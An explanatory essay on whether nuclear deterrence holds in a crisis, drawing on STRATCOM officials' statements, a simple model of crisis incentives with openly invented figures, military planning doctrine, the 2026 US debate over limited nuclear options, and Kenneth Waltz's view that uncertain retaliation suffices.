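# Can nuclear deterrence be relied on in a crisis?

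## What Strategic Command said, and how nuclear deterrence is meant to work

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect nuclear retaliation whose harm would outweigh any gain. Nine countries own nuclear weapons, and all of them rely on deterrence in some form. In the United States, Strategic Command (STRATCOM) operates the nuclear forces and plans their use. Because deterrence might fail, STRATCOM must also be ready to fight. In *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, General Anthony Cotton (2025), STRATCOM's commander at the time, told a Senate subcommittee that the command's mission was to deter strategic attack and, "when directed, prevail in conflict".

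In *Nuclear War* (2024), the American journalist Annie Jacobsen pairs two statements from Strategic Command. In a post pinned to the top of its Twitter page, the command said that every capability in the US Department of Defense "is underpinned by the fact that strategic deterrence will hold". Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, the command's deputy, said in a speech at Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, "Everything unravels itself if those things are not true." Jacobsen calls the Sandia audience private, and the pairing suggests that the command has worries about deterrence that it doesn't express in public.

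### Where the two sentences come from

Bussiere said both sentences, the second directly after the first, at an all-hands staff meeting at Sandia on 24 August 2022, according to the laboratory's own report in Sandia Lab News, *USSTRATCOM deputy commander visits the Labs*. Cohen (2022), in *Strategic Command's No. 2 picked to run Air Force nuclear enterprise*, quoted the same pair on 12 October and also placed them at Sandia in August. The speaker, place and words match Jacobsen's quotation, so there is little doubt that this is the talk she means. Bussiere was deputy commander at the time, a post he held from April 2020 to December 2022 according to the U.S. Air Force's *General Thomas A. Bussiere*.

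The pinned post is harder to date. Its wording, as Jacobsen gives it, matches the first half of Bussiere's remark, but the idea predates his talk. Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of Strategic Command, opened a 2021 speech with nearly the same claim.

Calling the remark "private" is only partly accurate. The audience was laboratory employees, and the public could not attend, but the laboratory then printed the remark in its newsletter, and a newspaper repeated it within two months. Jacobsen described the occasion more precisely to Mechanic (2024), in *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of ‘Nuclear War’*, as an unclassified discussion with insiders.

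Bussiere's talk was titled "STRATCOM's Perspective on Deterrence: Integrated Deterrence and Multi-Actor Deterrence". Sandia Lab News reported that he spoke about Russian threats of nuclear war and the growth of China's arsenal, then told the laboratory's staff how much the command depended on their work. Asked what Sandia could do about the nuclear build-up in Russia and China, he put recruiting talented people first and keeping the stockpile up to date second. In that setting, the warning that everything unravels without deterrence is a justification for the laboratory rather than a confession, because if all other military power rests on deterrence, it also depends on the people who maintain the warheads.

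Bussiere's sentences do not conflict when read in the order he delivered them. He first said that everything else the military does depends on one condition, and then said what follows if that condition fails.

The problem is the word "fact", because nobody can know in advance that deterrence *will* hold. Richard used a better word in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2022, when he called it an "assumption". Military planners treat a planning assumption as true, without proof, because they cannot write the plan otherwise. Planners who want to move an army division across the Pacific, for instance, assume that the ports at both ends will still exist. Bussiere's second sentence makes it clear that he was describing dependence on such an assumption, but a reader who saw only the pinned post could easily have taken it for an assurance.

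In the talk, "everything" refers to the capabilities of the Department of Defense, meaning the ships, aircraft and war plans that nobody designed to work during a nuclear exchange. Jacobsen takes it to mean much more. She told Mechanic that the quotation was "along the lines of" deterrence failing and it all unravelling, and she added a timescale of seconds, minutes and hours that does not appear in the laboratory's report. Her book imagines civilisation ending in little more than an hour. A first nuclear explosion might lead to that, but Bussiere's remark is not evidence that it would.

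### The threat and what makes it believable

General John Hyten, an earlier head of Strategic Command, promised that the United States would answer an adversary who crossed the line "with overwhelming power in a way that will ruin your day", as quoted in Air University's *Stratcom chief deterrence keeps major power conflicts off world stage*.

A threat like this cannot stop a missile in flight. Defences could in principle, and strategists speak of "deterrence by denial" when an attacker holds back because the attack would probably fail. The United States cannot deter a large nuclear attack this way. Jacobsen told Mechanic that it has 44 interceptor missiles, while Russia has 1,674 warheads ready for launch. Even if every interceptor hit, more than 97 in every 100 warheads would still get through, and in tests the interceptors have worked only about half the time. The country's protection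 therefore depends on a foreign leader expecting the threat to be carried out.

Strategists use the word *credibility* for how far an adversary believes that a threat of retaliation would be carried out. Credibility has a physical side and a human one. On the physical side, the adversary must believe that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to do terrible damage in return. If a first strike could destroy the whole American arsenal, the threat would be empty, and a nervous rival might feel pressure to strike early. Weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate make up a *second-strike force*. For the United States, these are mainly the missiles on submarines, which an enemy cannot easily find. Bombers can survive if they take off in time. Missiles in fixed silos are the most exposed because their locations are known.

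Deterrence also depends on a leader's will to use the weapons that survive an attack. A president whose country had just lost several cities would probably retaliate, and few foreign leaders would risk assuming otherwise. The threat is harder to believe when the attack is on another country. Under *extended deterrence*, the United States threatens nuclear retaliation on behalf of its allies, which means that a president would have to put American cities at risk over the loss of a foreign one. US defence leaders make no distinction between the two cases in public. Audacy's *Nuclear deterrence remains Defense Department's highest priority mission* gives the stated aim as ensuring that no adversary ever believes it could use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies "for any reason, under any circumstances". An extended threat has to persuade allies as well as adversaries, so a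 policy review from the Carnegie Endowment calls for a nuclear doctrine credible enough to deter adversaries and reassure allies. Reassurance matters because an ally that stopped believing in American protection might build its own bomb.

### What it would mean for deterrence to hold

Bussiere spoke of *strategic* deterrence, the US military's term for preventing attacks on vital interests with space, cyber and conventional means as well as nuclear forces. Richard (2021) told senators that the nuclear forces and the systems behind them deter both "nuclear and non-nuclear strategic attacks". A non-nuclear strategic attack might disable a country's power grid or blind its satellites.

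"Deterrence will hold" can mean very different things. In the narrowest sense, it means that no adversary will use a nuclear weapon, and none has since 1945, whatever the reason. It could also mean that nuclear-armed states will not fight a major war with one another, which is a stronger claim but a vaguer one, because it depends on which wars count as major. If it meant that nobody attacks a nuclear-armed state at all, it would already be false, because Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 from Britain, which had nuclear weapons and did not use them.

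How successful deterrence looks depends on the standard used to judge it, and speakers often switch standards. An official can cite decades without nuclear use as proof of success and then ask for money to deter cyberattacks, which happen every day. The plainest standard is the narrow one, under which "deterrence failure", without further qualification, means an adversary's use of a nuclear weapon. The US military openly prepares for that outcome. In Clark's *Military Leaders Say Maintaining U.S. Strategic Edge Requires Continued Investment*, Cotton tells senators that his forces stand ready to "respond decisively should deterrence fail".

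The narrow test oddly counts a launch by mistake as a failure of deterrence, even though the threat of retaliation can only dissuade someone who is considering an attack. A leader who fires because a computer wrongly reports incoming missiles believes that the other side has already attacked.

### From warning to order

Because credibility depends on an adversary's belief that retaliation would come, the United States maintains a system for ordering it at any hour, even under attack. The military calls this system nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that warn of an attack and carry the president's orders. It has to work within the flight time of a missile, which is about 27 minutes from Russia to the United States and might be half that or less from a submarine near the coast.

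Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine within seconds of ignition. Analysts use the plume and the early path to estimate what kind of missile it is and where it is heading. Ground-based radars detect the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Radars work on a different physical principle, so a fault or misleading light that causes a false satellite detection should not affect them too. Officers in command centres at the Pentagon, in Colorado and in Nebraska compare the satellite and radar data and judge whether the attack is real. Neither sensor can show what the missile carries, so nobody knows whether it is nuclear until it lands. Jacobsen's fictional president asks how anyone knows that the weapon is nuclear, a question she includes in her interview with Mechanic.

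If the officers judge the warning to be serious, they bring the president into a secure call. A military aide who is never far away carries a satchel, known as the football, with the list of prepared strike options. The commander of Strategic Command explains the options. The president chooses one, or none, and proves his or her identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a short coded order to the crews, who check it against codes in their safes and fire. According to Jacobsen, land-based missiles could leave in as little as a minute and submarine missiles in about 15 minutes.

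The president would have about six minutes to decide how to respond. Detecting the incoming missile, confirming it and assembling the call take up the early part of its flight, and crews need the last part to launch their own missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. Mechanic notes that the president in Jacobsen's scenario has never rehearsed this decision. Former defence secretaries and national security advisers told Jacobsen that this was realistic.

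The president can order the use of the entire arsenal without anyone else's agreement, a principle the Arms Control Association calls *sole authority* in a review of the book. Advisers may object, but neither the defence secretary nor Congress has a veto. Officers further down the chain can legally refuse an illegal order, but Glen McDuff, a retired Los Alamos weapons engineer, told Jacobsen that she would do better to bet on winning the lottery than on a senior officer's refusal. Sole authority partly strengthens deterrence, since an adversary cannot hope that a committee will hesitate. The drawback is that one person has only a few minutes to judge whether a warning should lead to war.

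People disagree about how strongly the system pushes the president towards firing. US forces keep the option of *launch under attack*, which means firing the land-based missiles after an incoming attack is detected and before it lands. Jacobsen uses the older name "launch on warning" and describes it as a fixed policy under which waiting is impossible. The Arms Control Association also stresses that the silos are vulnerable, which creates pressure to fire the missiles before they can be destroyed. Defenders of the American posture reply that launch under attack is one option among several and obliges the president to do nothing. They are right that no rule compels a launch, and the submarines could retaliate hours or days later. But although no president has faced this decision, one who hears that hundreds of missiles will be lost within minutes may not feel free to wait.

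### Why a crisis changes the calculation

A small piece of arithmetic lies behind the belief that such a system prevents attacks. Suppose that a leader is considering a nuclear strike. Call the gain *G* if the strike goes unpunished, the loss *L* if retaliation follows, and *p* the chance of retaliation as the leader sees it. The strike then yields *G* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*. If holding back costs nothing, striking is worthwhile only when

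(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* > 0, which is the same as *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that *L* is far larger than almost any gain. If *G* is 1 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. An attacker who thinks the threat is 99 per cent likely to be a bluff still faces a 1 per cent chance of retaliation, about ten times the threshold. This is the arithmetical case for confidence in deterrence, and it explains why even a doubtful promise to defend an ally might be enough to deter an attack.

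The calculation assumes, however, that the leader can do nothing and lose nothing. In calm times that is nearly true. In a crisis it may not be, because holding back could mean defeat in a conventional war, the fall of the regime, or waiting for an enemy who is about to strike first. Call this expected loss from restraint *S*. Striking now has to beat −*S* instead of zero:

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* > −*S*, which is the same as *p* < (*G* + *S*)/(*G* + *L*).

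With *S* at 200 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold rises to 201/1,001, or about 20 per cent. Retaliation would do the same damage as before, but the leader must now think it about two hundred times more likely before being deterred. The table keeps *G* at 1 and *L* at 1,000 and varies only *S*, the harm from holding back. In the last two rows, an enemy first strike would do as much damage as retaliation.

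| What the leader expects from holding back | *S* | Striking pays if the chance of retaliation is below |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 0 | 0.1% |
| A humiliating retreat | 10 | 1.1% |
| Loss of a border province | 50 | 5.1% |
| Defeat in a war that may bring down the regime | 200 | 20.1% |
| An even chance that the enemy strikes first | 500 | 50.0% |
| A 90% chance that the enemy strikes first | 900 | 90.0% |

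When *S* is much bigger than *G*, the prize hardly affects the leader's decision, and the threshold is close to *S* divided by *L*. The leader is then comparing two disasters, and the threat deters only if it makes striking look like the worse one.

The same arithmetic shows how a threat that looks strong enough can fall short. The chance of retaliation is the product of three probabilities: that the weapons survive, that the order gets through, and that the president gives it. Suppose an adversary puts the first two at 80 per cent each and the third at 30 per cent, because the victim is only an ally. The adversary would then put the chance of retaliation at about 19 per cent, which is far above the peacetime threshold of 0.1 per cent but slightly below the threshold in the crisis with *S* at 200.

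Strategic Command described this situation publicly in April 2021, when it posted on social media that a conflict could quickly drive an adversary to "consider nuclear use as their least bad option". Futurism was puzzled that the command posted this without explanation, and took it as a preview of the command's annual statement to Congress. *US nuclear arms posture sends misleading signals to trap adversaries* (2021), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, suggested that the post was an attempt to lure China and Russia into an arms race. In terms of the formula, the post is about *S*, because a strike becomes the "least bad option" when every alternative looks ruinous.

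A government can therefore strengthen deterrence in a crisis by making retaliation more certain or more damaging, or by making restraint less frightening, for example by convincing the adversary that no attack is coming and that its regime will survive. Each of these efforts can undermine the other. For example, an adversary with *S* at 200 who puts the chance of retaliation at 25 per cent is deterred. The United States then moves bombers forward and raises its alert level, and the adversary now puts that chance at 30 per cent. If the same moves look like preparations for a first strike and push *S* up to 350, the threshold rises to 35 per cent and deterrence fails, even though the threat has become more credible.

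These numbers are invented, and no one has shown that leaders decide by weighing probabilities this way. The formula is useful mainly for showing which beliefs matter and in what direction. Richard Garwin, who designed the first thermonuclear device, told Jacobsen he had always most feared a leader who launches for reasons that no one else will ever know, and the formula doesn't cover that case. Under the formula, deterrence can also fail after a false warning. A leader who is convinced that enemy missiles are already in the air puts *S* close to *L*, and then even the threat of certain punishment gives no reason to wait.

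## The planners' view: deterrence holds as long as the threat stays credible

Strategic Command has little influence over how much an adversary fears holding back, but it can do a great deal about the chance of retaliation. Its submarines stay hidden at sea, its engineers protect the communication links against cyberattack, and its staff rehearse passing an order from the president to a missile crew. In the planners' view, deterrence is reliable as long as this work keeps the threat believable, and becomes unreliable if the country neglects it. Admiral Charles Richard, who led the command from 2019 to 2022, often made this case in public.

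### Richard's argument

In February 2021 Richard wrote in Proceedings, the journal of the US Naval Institute, that a regional crisis with Russia or China could quickly turn nuclear if either government thought a conventional defeat would bring it down. He wanted the armed forces to stop assuming that nuclear use was impossible and to treat it as "a very real possibility".

Three months later, in a webinar on 7 May transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of Strategic Deterrence and Nuclear Modernization* (2021), Richard said that calling deterrence the Pentagon's top priority sounds a little academic. In practice, he said, every operational plan and every other capability in the department depends on the assumption that strategic deterrence, and nuclear deterrence in particular, is holding. If it isn't, nothing else will work "the way it was designed". He was arguing against people who treat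 nuclear weapons separately, with an "independent rheostat", or dial, for choosing how much risk to run. In his account, a government that accepts more nuclear risk also accepts more risk for every ship and brigade it would send to a regional war.

Later that year he told the Hudson Institute's Rebeccah Heinrichs, in *A Conversation with Admiral Richard*, that deterrence was "a type of permissive operating condition". Commanders need it in place before the rest of the force can do its job, much as surgeons need electricity, though their schedules never mention it. Richard also complained that the Department of Defense had very little expertise left in strategic deterrence, which may be why he kept returning to the point.

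By March 2022 the wording had shifted from deterrence "is holding" to "will hold". Richard (2022) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that if deterrence failed, no other plan or capability in the Defense Department would "work as designed". This claim is narrower than his deputy's statement at Sandia that "everything unravels", because a plan that no longer works as designed might still work badly, slowly, or with consequences the president would not accept.

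Richard told the senators in the same testimony that every day his command measured the risk that deterrence would fail, and that the department could no longer assume the risk was always low, "particularly during a crisis". He had said at Brookings that over the previous 30 years one could reasonably assume the risk was low, though never zero.

Richard's best argument for confidence concerns the surprise attack, which strategists call a "bolt out of the blue". Some critics of the nuclear forces think such an attack is so improbable that preparing for it wastes money. Richard agreed that it was improbable, but said, "Bolt out of the blue is very unlikely because we made it unlikely." The United States built missile submarines that an attacker could not find and gave itself the ability to launch under attack, so a surprise strike would probably fail to disarm it. He warned that if the country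 gave those up, a rival might start to consider such a strike again. The decades without an attack cannot confirm this on their own, since they would have been just as calm if no rival had ever wanted to attack. But his reasoning doesn't depend on that record, because an attacker who cannot find the submarines cannot expect to escape retaliation, whatever the attacker's motives.

The command also plans for failures of its own equipment. The American nuclear forces have three "legs": land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Richard said he had to be able to meet every objective the president set even after losing one leg completely, though with less flexibility. He had only two legs available day to day, because the bombers need time and a presidential order before they are ready.

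Richard was much less confident about a conventional war that turned nuclear. He called limited nuclear use growing out of such a war "a far more stressing challenge" than a surprise attack, and told Heinrichs that the military should be "far more humble" about its ability to control escalation. He also pointed out that most deterrence theory describes two rivals, whereas the United States now had to deter Russia and China at once, and by different means.

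### What planners mean by an assumption

Richard said that every plan assumes deterrence will hold, and also that the military must treat nuclear use as a real possibility. The rules for military planning show how both can be true.

Those rules are in Joint Publication 5-0 (JP 5-0), the manual for operations involving more than one US armed service. Alan Hammons quotes the 2017 edition in *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a primer for planning staffs. A fact is "a statement of information known to be true". An assumption is a supposition about the present or future that is "presumed to be true in the absence of facts", and it must be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue". Marshall (2011) quotes nearly the same definition from an earlier edition in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*.

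The assumption that deterrence will hold is clearly essential, because planners cannot schedule an army's movements if any port on the route might be destroyed on any day. It is also logical, because the threat of retaliation gives an adversary a reason to hold back. It is plainly realistic in peacetime, but it is harder to say whether it is realistic in a war against a nuclear-armed state. Planners are preparing for such a war, and that is when Richard thought the risk was highest.

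Hammons also advises planners to write assumptions in the future tense, with "will" or "will not". In one of his examples, an ally *will* allow access to its airfields and ports when fighting begins, though the planners know it might refuse. "Strategic deterrence will hold" has the same form, and planners use it as a premise, not a forecast.

A plan that takes deterrence as a premise assumes that deterrence will hold, without estimating how likely that is, as a forecast could. Suppose that a plan to defend an ally has an 80 per cent chance of success if deterrence holds. If there is a 10 per cent chance that deterrence fails, and the plan is useless in that case, the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. A general who hears only the 80 per cent figure will overestimate the plan's chance of success.

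Even 72 per cent may be too high, because the two risks are connected. New Paradigms Forum's *Requirements and Challenges for U.S. Theater Nuclear Capabilities* points out that even if the United States won with conventional weapons, the prospect of defeat might drive its adversaries to use nuclear weapons on a limited scale. If so, deterrence is most likely to fail when the conventional plan is succeeding, and planners who treat the two risks as independent will miss the main danger.

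JP 5-0 guards against some of this by requiring planners to keep checking their assumptions as events develop. Hammons says they should also think through what happens if each assumption proves false. This gives the staff a list of branch plans, or alternatives they can prepare in advance. Richard's two positions are compatible because the main plan can assume that deterrence holds, provided someone has written a branch plan in case it fails.

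Hammons also passes on a warning from senior officials: "Don't wish away the problem." His example of a bad assumption is that American forces will control the sea by the ninth day of a war. Controlling the sea is the navy's job, so a planner who assumes it has assumed part of what the plan must achieve. By the same rule, Strategic Command cannot assume that deterrence will hold, because making it hold is the command's job. A planner in the Pacific may assume it, because another command is responsible for it. The danger is that each staff treats nuclear use as the other's problem, which is close to what Richard meant by the box and the dial.

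### A reinforcement plan under nuclear threat

Planners sending an army division by sea to an ally in the western Pacific would assume that the ally will open its ports, that commercial ships will supplement the navy's transports and that the ports will keep working. Richard told the Senate that China's DF-26 missile can reach "critically important ports, airfields and bases" in the region and can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

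Suppose the division needs 30 ships and the ally has two large ports, each able to unload three ships a day. The whole force would be ashore in five days, but the ports would be excellent targets. The planners could instead use six small harbours, each unloading one ship every two days. The table shows how long the job takes if nuclear strikes destroy some of the ports or harbours before unloading starts. All the figures are invented.

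| Ports in the plan | None destroyed | One destroyed | Two destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large ports | 5 days | 10 days | The division cannot land |
| Six small harbours | 10 days | 12 days | 15 days |

Spreading the ships across six harbours makes the plan much sturdier, because losing one harbour adds two days and no pair of warheads can stop the landing. But it takes ten days even if nobody fires anything. If the ally can hold out for only a week, the planners have to use the large ports and gamble that deterrence holds. China would have gained five days or forced that gamble just by owning the missile.

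Other assumptions may also fail. The ally's government may close its ports once it realises that American ships make them nuclear targets. Civilian crews may refuse to sail. The president may decide against sending thousands of soldiers into a harbour that one missile could destroy. If missiles start hitting the ports, the defenders will not know until impact whether the next one is nuclear, because the DF-26 can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

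A good branch plan can deal with part of this. It might include missile defences around the harbours, protective equipment for the troops and a way to unload across beaches. It might also rely more on bombers and submarines that don't need the ally's ports. But the president would still have to decide how to respond after a nuclear weapon had destroyed a port and killed thousands of people there. The regional commander cannot settle that question, and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 arguing about it.

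### The strategy review of 2026

Liang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* that Robert Kadlec, the assistant defence secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, announced a "nuclear strategy review" to a House subcommittee on 17 March 2026. The review replaced the full nuclear posture review that recent administrations had carried out. Kadlec said that officials would study whether the planned forces were sufficient against two nuclear peers. In his written statement, he said that American forces should be able to deter Russia and China together, even while fighting a large non-nuclear war against one of them.

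At Strategic Command's annual symposium in Omaha on 5 August, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, argued for more limited nuclear options. These are plans to use one or a few nuclear weapons, usually of lower yield (explosive power), to affect a regional war. Five people familiar with the work had told NBC News that the new strategy would emphasise shorter-range tactical weapons in case of a regional war with China or Russia (excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News*, 2026).

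Like Richard, Colby thinks the consequences of a mass attack on the United States would deter any country capable of launching one. He said that "what I would fear more is a regional war" in which one side used nuclear weapons locally and the fighting spread, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*. In such a war, the adversary might well care more than the United States about the outcome. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, a speech to officers at the National War College in May, Colby (2026) said that an opponent fighting close to home may see its prestige, security and political survival at stake.

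A threat of massive retaliation is hard to believe in those circumstances. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) quotes Colby's objection that large strategic options could bring a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about". He said it was more plausible that political leaders would refuse to use them. An adversary who expected that refusal could use one small weapon against a port and leave the president to choose between doing nothing and starting an all-out nuclear war. Colby wants the president to have an option in between that he or she would actually order.

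The invented numbers from the earlier calculation illustrate when this might work. The adversary loses 1,000 if it suffers full retaliation and 200 if it holds back. There is a 64 per cent chance that American weapons survive and the order gets through. The adversary thinks that the president would order full retaliation 30 per cent of the time and otherwise do nothing. The president then gains a limited option that does a tenth as much damage.

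| What the adversary expects the president to do | Full reply | Limited reply | No nuclear reply | Expected loss from striking | Is the adversary deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a full reply is available | 30% | – | 70% | 192 | No |
| The limited reply mostly replaces doing nothing | 30% | 60% | 10% | 230 | Yes |
| The limited reply also replaces some full replies | 20% | 70% | 10% | 173 | No |

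In the second row, the new option closes the gap that worries Colby. In the third row, the president is just as likely to respond, but the adversary expects a milder response, so deterrence is weaker than at the start. The case for limited options therefore depends on whether they replace inaction or a harsher response. Colby insists on the more favourable reading: "It's not taking away options for the president. It's adding credible options." But keeping the large options in the plans does not guarantee that foreign leaders will think a president as likely as before to choose them.

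Correll calls his broader argument "escalation maneuver". According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), he told reporters that the president needs choices ranging from non-kinetic measures, such as cyber operations, through conventional weapons and a limited nuclear exchange to the highest level of war. He also argued that a greater variety of launchers in a region would create "ambiguity" about what was there, making an adversary slower to consider using a nuclear weapon.

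That ambiguity could increase another risk Colby feared. At the same symposium he warned that one side could misread a military move as preparation for a total attack and, with very little time to decide, respond on a far greater scale than anyone expected. Not knowing which American launchers are nuclear gives an adversary more reason to be cautious, but also to assume that launchers on the move are preparing for a nuclear attack.

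### How new the idea is

The strategy's emphasis on limited options has a long history, although NBC's sources described the strategy as a challenge to decades of settled policy. Colby's *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options* traces the interest in controlling escalation, and in forces suited to more selective use, to the Cold War. Richard said at Brookings that the American strategy of flexible responses went back to the Kennedy administration, and he named Eisenhower's "New Look", which relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, as the exception.

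The United States already owns weapons for the purpose. Liang lists the B61-12, an air-dropped bomb, and the W76-2, a lower-yield warhead for submarine-launched Trident missiles. A new air-launched cruise missile with an adjustable yield is entering full production, and the navy plans to have a nuclear cruise missile at sea by 2032. The W76-2's yield is low only by nuclear standards. Analysts commonly put it at around five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's.

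The W76-2 also poses a practical problem because it flies on the same missile as much larger warheads, and no radar can tell them apart. Russian officers who detected a single Trident launch would have to trust that it was meant to be limited. Supporters can answer that nobody begins an all-out attack with one missile, so the Russians would have good reason to wait. A bomb or cruise missile delivered by aircraft doesn't look like the start of a strategic missile attack, but the aircraft has to get through air defences.

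The larger change is that the Pentagon might stop pursuing damage limitation, which means destroying or intercepting an enemy's nuclear weapons to reduce the harm they can do. American planners have pursued it for decades, but NBC reported that the review would de-emphasise this requirement for the strategic forces. Colby came close to explaining why when he told the symposium that, since both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate".

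### The case for a bigger force

Many people who share Colby's view of deterrence think he has it backwards. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes them, they argue that a threat to use a small nuclear weapon is believable only if the adversary dares not reply in kind, and that the adversary will hold back only if it would fare much worse in an all-out war. On this view, a limited option is usable only with strategic superiority, because without it a president who fires one weapon merely invites one in return. An unnamed congressional staffer told NBC it was "hard to imagine" a study more out of line with President Trump's promise to make the nuclear deterrent great again.

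The growth of China's arsenal explains the urgency. In his 2022 testimony, Richard described three new Chinese missile fields with about 120 silos each. If planners aimed two warheads at every silo, to allow for misses and duds, they would need 720. The United States can deliver about 1,800 warheads promptly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), so the Chinese silos would take up 40 per cent of them before any were assigned to Russian targets. Congress has paid for reopening missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and has ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on land-based missiles.

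The two groups disagree about what such an attack would achieve. Richard expected China to have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. If an American strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, 100 would be left. Supporters of damage limitation are right that 100 nuclear explosions would kill far fewer Americans than 1,000. But by Colby's reasoning, no president would accept even a fraction of that loss over an interest short of national survival. If Beijing understands this, superiority adds little to the threat. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the administration had not abandoned damage limitation against either rival. He thought it had put off the problem of achieving it against both at once.

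Some in the debate do not treat the two programmes as alternatives. In *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, Lyons (2026) argues that modernising the inherited US force is not enough against two peers, and warns that a force able to retaliate massively may still fall short if it lacks credible options for a regional war. The Senate Armed Services Committee leans towards this view, and its draft of this year's defence bill recommends new air- and ground-launched tactical weapons.

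### Whether limited options make nuclear war likelier

In *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association reject both programmes, though not equally. They would welcome an end to damage limitation. A government that believes the United States can destroy its missiles on the ground has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, so a policy meant to protect the United States makes war more likely. In the terms used earlier, damage limitation raises *S*, the loss the adversary expects from holding back. Dropping the requirement would also remove the main argument for a larger arsenal.

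They object to new tactical weapons because a usable weapon is one that somebody may use. This follows from the idea of credibility. In the table above, the limited option raises the chance that the president orders a nuclear reply from 30 to 90 per cent. American nuclear replies would then become rarer only if adversaries launched nuclear attacks less than a third as often. Colby and Correll think that deterrence would improve enough to justify the greater chance of a reply. No war has tested whether a nuclear exchange would stay limited, and Kimball and Liang add that nobody can guarantee that even the smallest one would.

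The arithmetic so far covers only a US response to a nuclear attack, but critics also worry that the United States might use nuclear weapons first. US policy allows a president to do so in extreme circumstances, including after a major non-nuclear attack. Colby and Correll said that this would not change, and neither made clear whether the additional weapons were for starting a nuclear exchange or for answering one. Colby's earlier writings make the question reasonable. According to the Arms Control Association, he predicted in 2014 that Washington might rely on nuclear weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces. In *If You Want Peace, Prepare for Nuclear War* (2018), he wrote that the United States needed the strategy and weapons to "fight a limited nuclear war and come out on top". A report he co-wrote in 2022 recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and arms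 factories. By contrast, Kadlec told Congress in March 2026 that the arsenal's role against China was "not to fight and win a nuclear war" but to keep China from escalating to one.

Defenders of the review reply that the other side already has these weapons. Liang reports Strategic Command's estimate that Russia has up to 2,000 warheads for regional use, in addition to 2,600 strategic ones. Giving up limited options does not stop an opponent from using its own. This is a good reason to have some limited options, as the United States already does, but a weaker reason to add more types unless Russian or Chinese leaders believe the existing ones leave a gap they could exploit. Neither Colby nor Correll has offered public evidence that those leaders believe this.

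The public will probably not see the review's reasoning. Colby said in August that the Pentagon would not release the review, and no public version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Klippenstein (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, that senators had received a closed briefing and that Colby, in written testimony, had described the Pentagon as "increasing" the nuclear options available to the president. By law, the administration must send Congress a summary of any change to its guidance on using nuclear weapons 60 days before the change takes effect.

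The policy works only if foreign leaders know about it, which makes secrecy awkward, and the speeches in Omaha were partly addressed to them. Chinese and Russian leaders will have heard that the United States wants options a president would be willing to use. They will also have heard its most senior policy official say that a president might well refuse the large options. That statement came years before some of the new weapons are due to arrive.

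## The view that fear of nuclear war makes deterrence sturdy

Colby sees a president's likely refusal to use the large nuclear options as a weakness that new weapons could fix. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought such doubts barely mattered. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) wrote that "uncertainty of response, not certainty, is required for deterrence." He argued that an attacker holds back even if it believes only that its victim *may* retaliate, because it could lose everything if it guesses wrong.

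If Waltz was right, a government can deter with much less than Strategic Command supposes. It needs some weapons that would survive an attack and an adversary who does not want to be ruined. It does not need to match the adversary's arsenal or own a suitable weapon for every stage of a war. Waltz thought these conditions were so easy to meet that he expected war to become less likely as nuclear weapons slowly spread to more countries.

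### A small chance of ruin

Waltz compared nuclear attacks with the gambles that governments take in ordinary wars. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although it could win only if several unlikely things happened. Its leaders hoped to seize resources, dig in and wait for the Americans to tire. Waltz argued that governments take such gambles when they expect defeat to be distant and the damage limited. A leader with conventional weapons can sensibly attack if success is probable, but attacking a nuclear-armed country makes sense only if success is almost certain. The 0.1 per cent threshold in the earlier calculation implies the same.

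Leaders do not need good intelligence to see that a nuclear war would be disastrous. Conventional wars often begin because both sides misjudge their strength and expect to do well, but the difference between losing two cities and losing ten hardly affects a decision to attack. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted to be able to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Waltz called such American estimates of what deterrence required "absurdly high".

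Waltz tested the point on China, which in 1979 had perhaps 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers. One analyst doubted that this force could deter the Soviet Union, which had probably located virtually all of it. Waltz replied that locating virtually all of it was not good enough. He could think of no objective worth risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, when Moscow might not survive either.

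Simple arithmetic supports him. If a country has 20 missiles and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 12 per cent. With 100 missiles and a 99 per cent chance against each, it is still only 37 per cent. These figures hold only if each strike succeeds or fails independently of the others. An attacker who found a way to locate every missile at once, or to cut the links that carry the order to fire, would have a much better chance of preventing retaliation.

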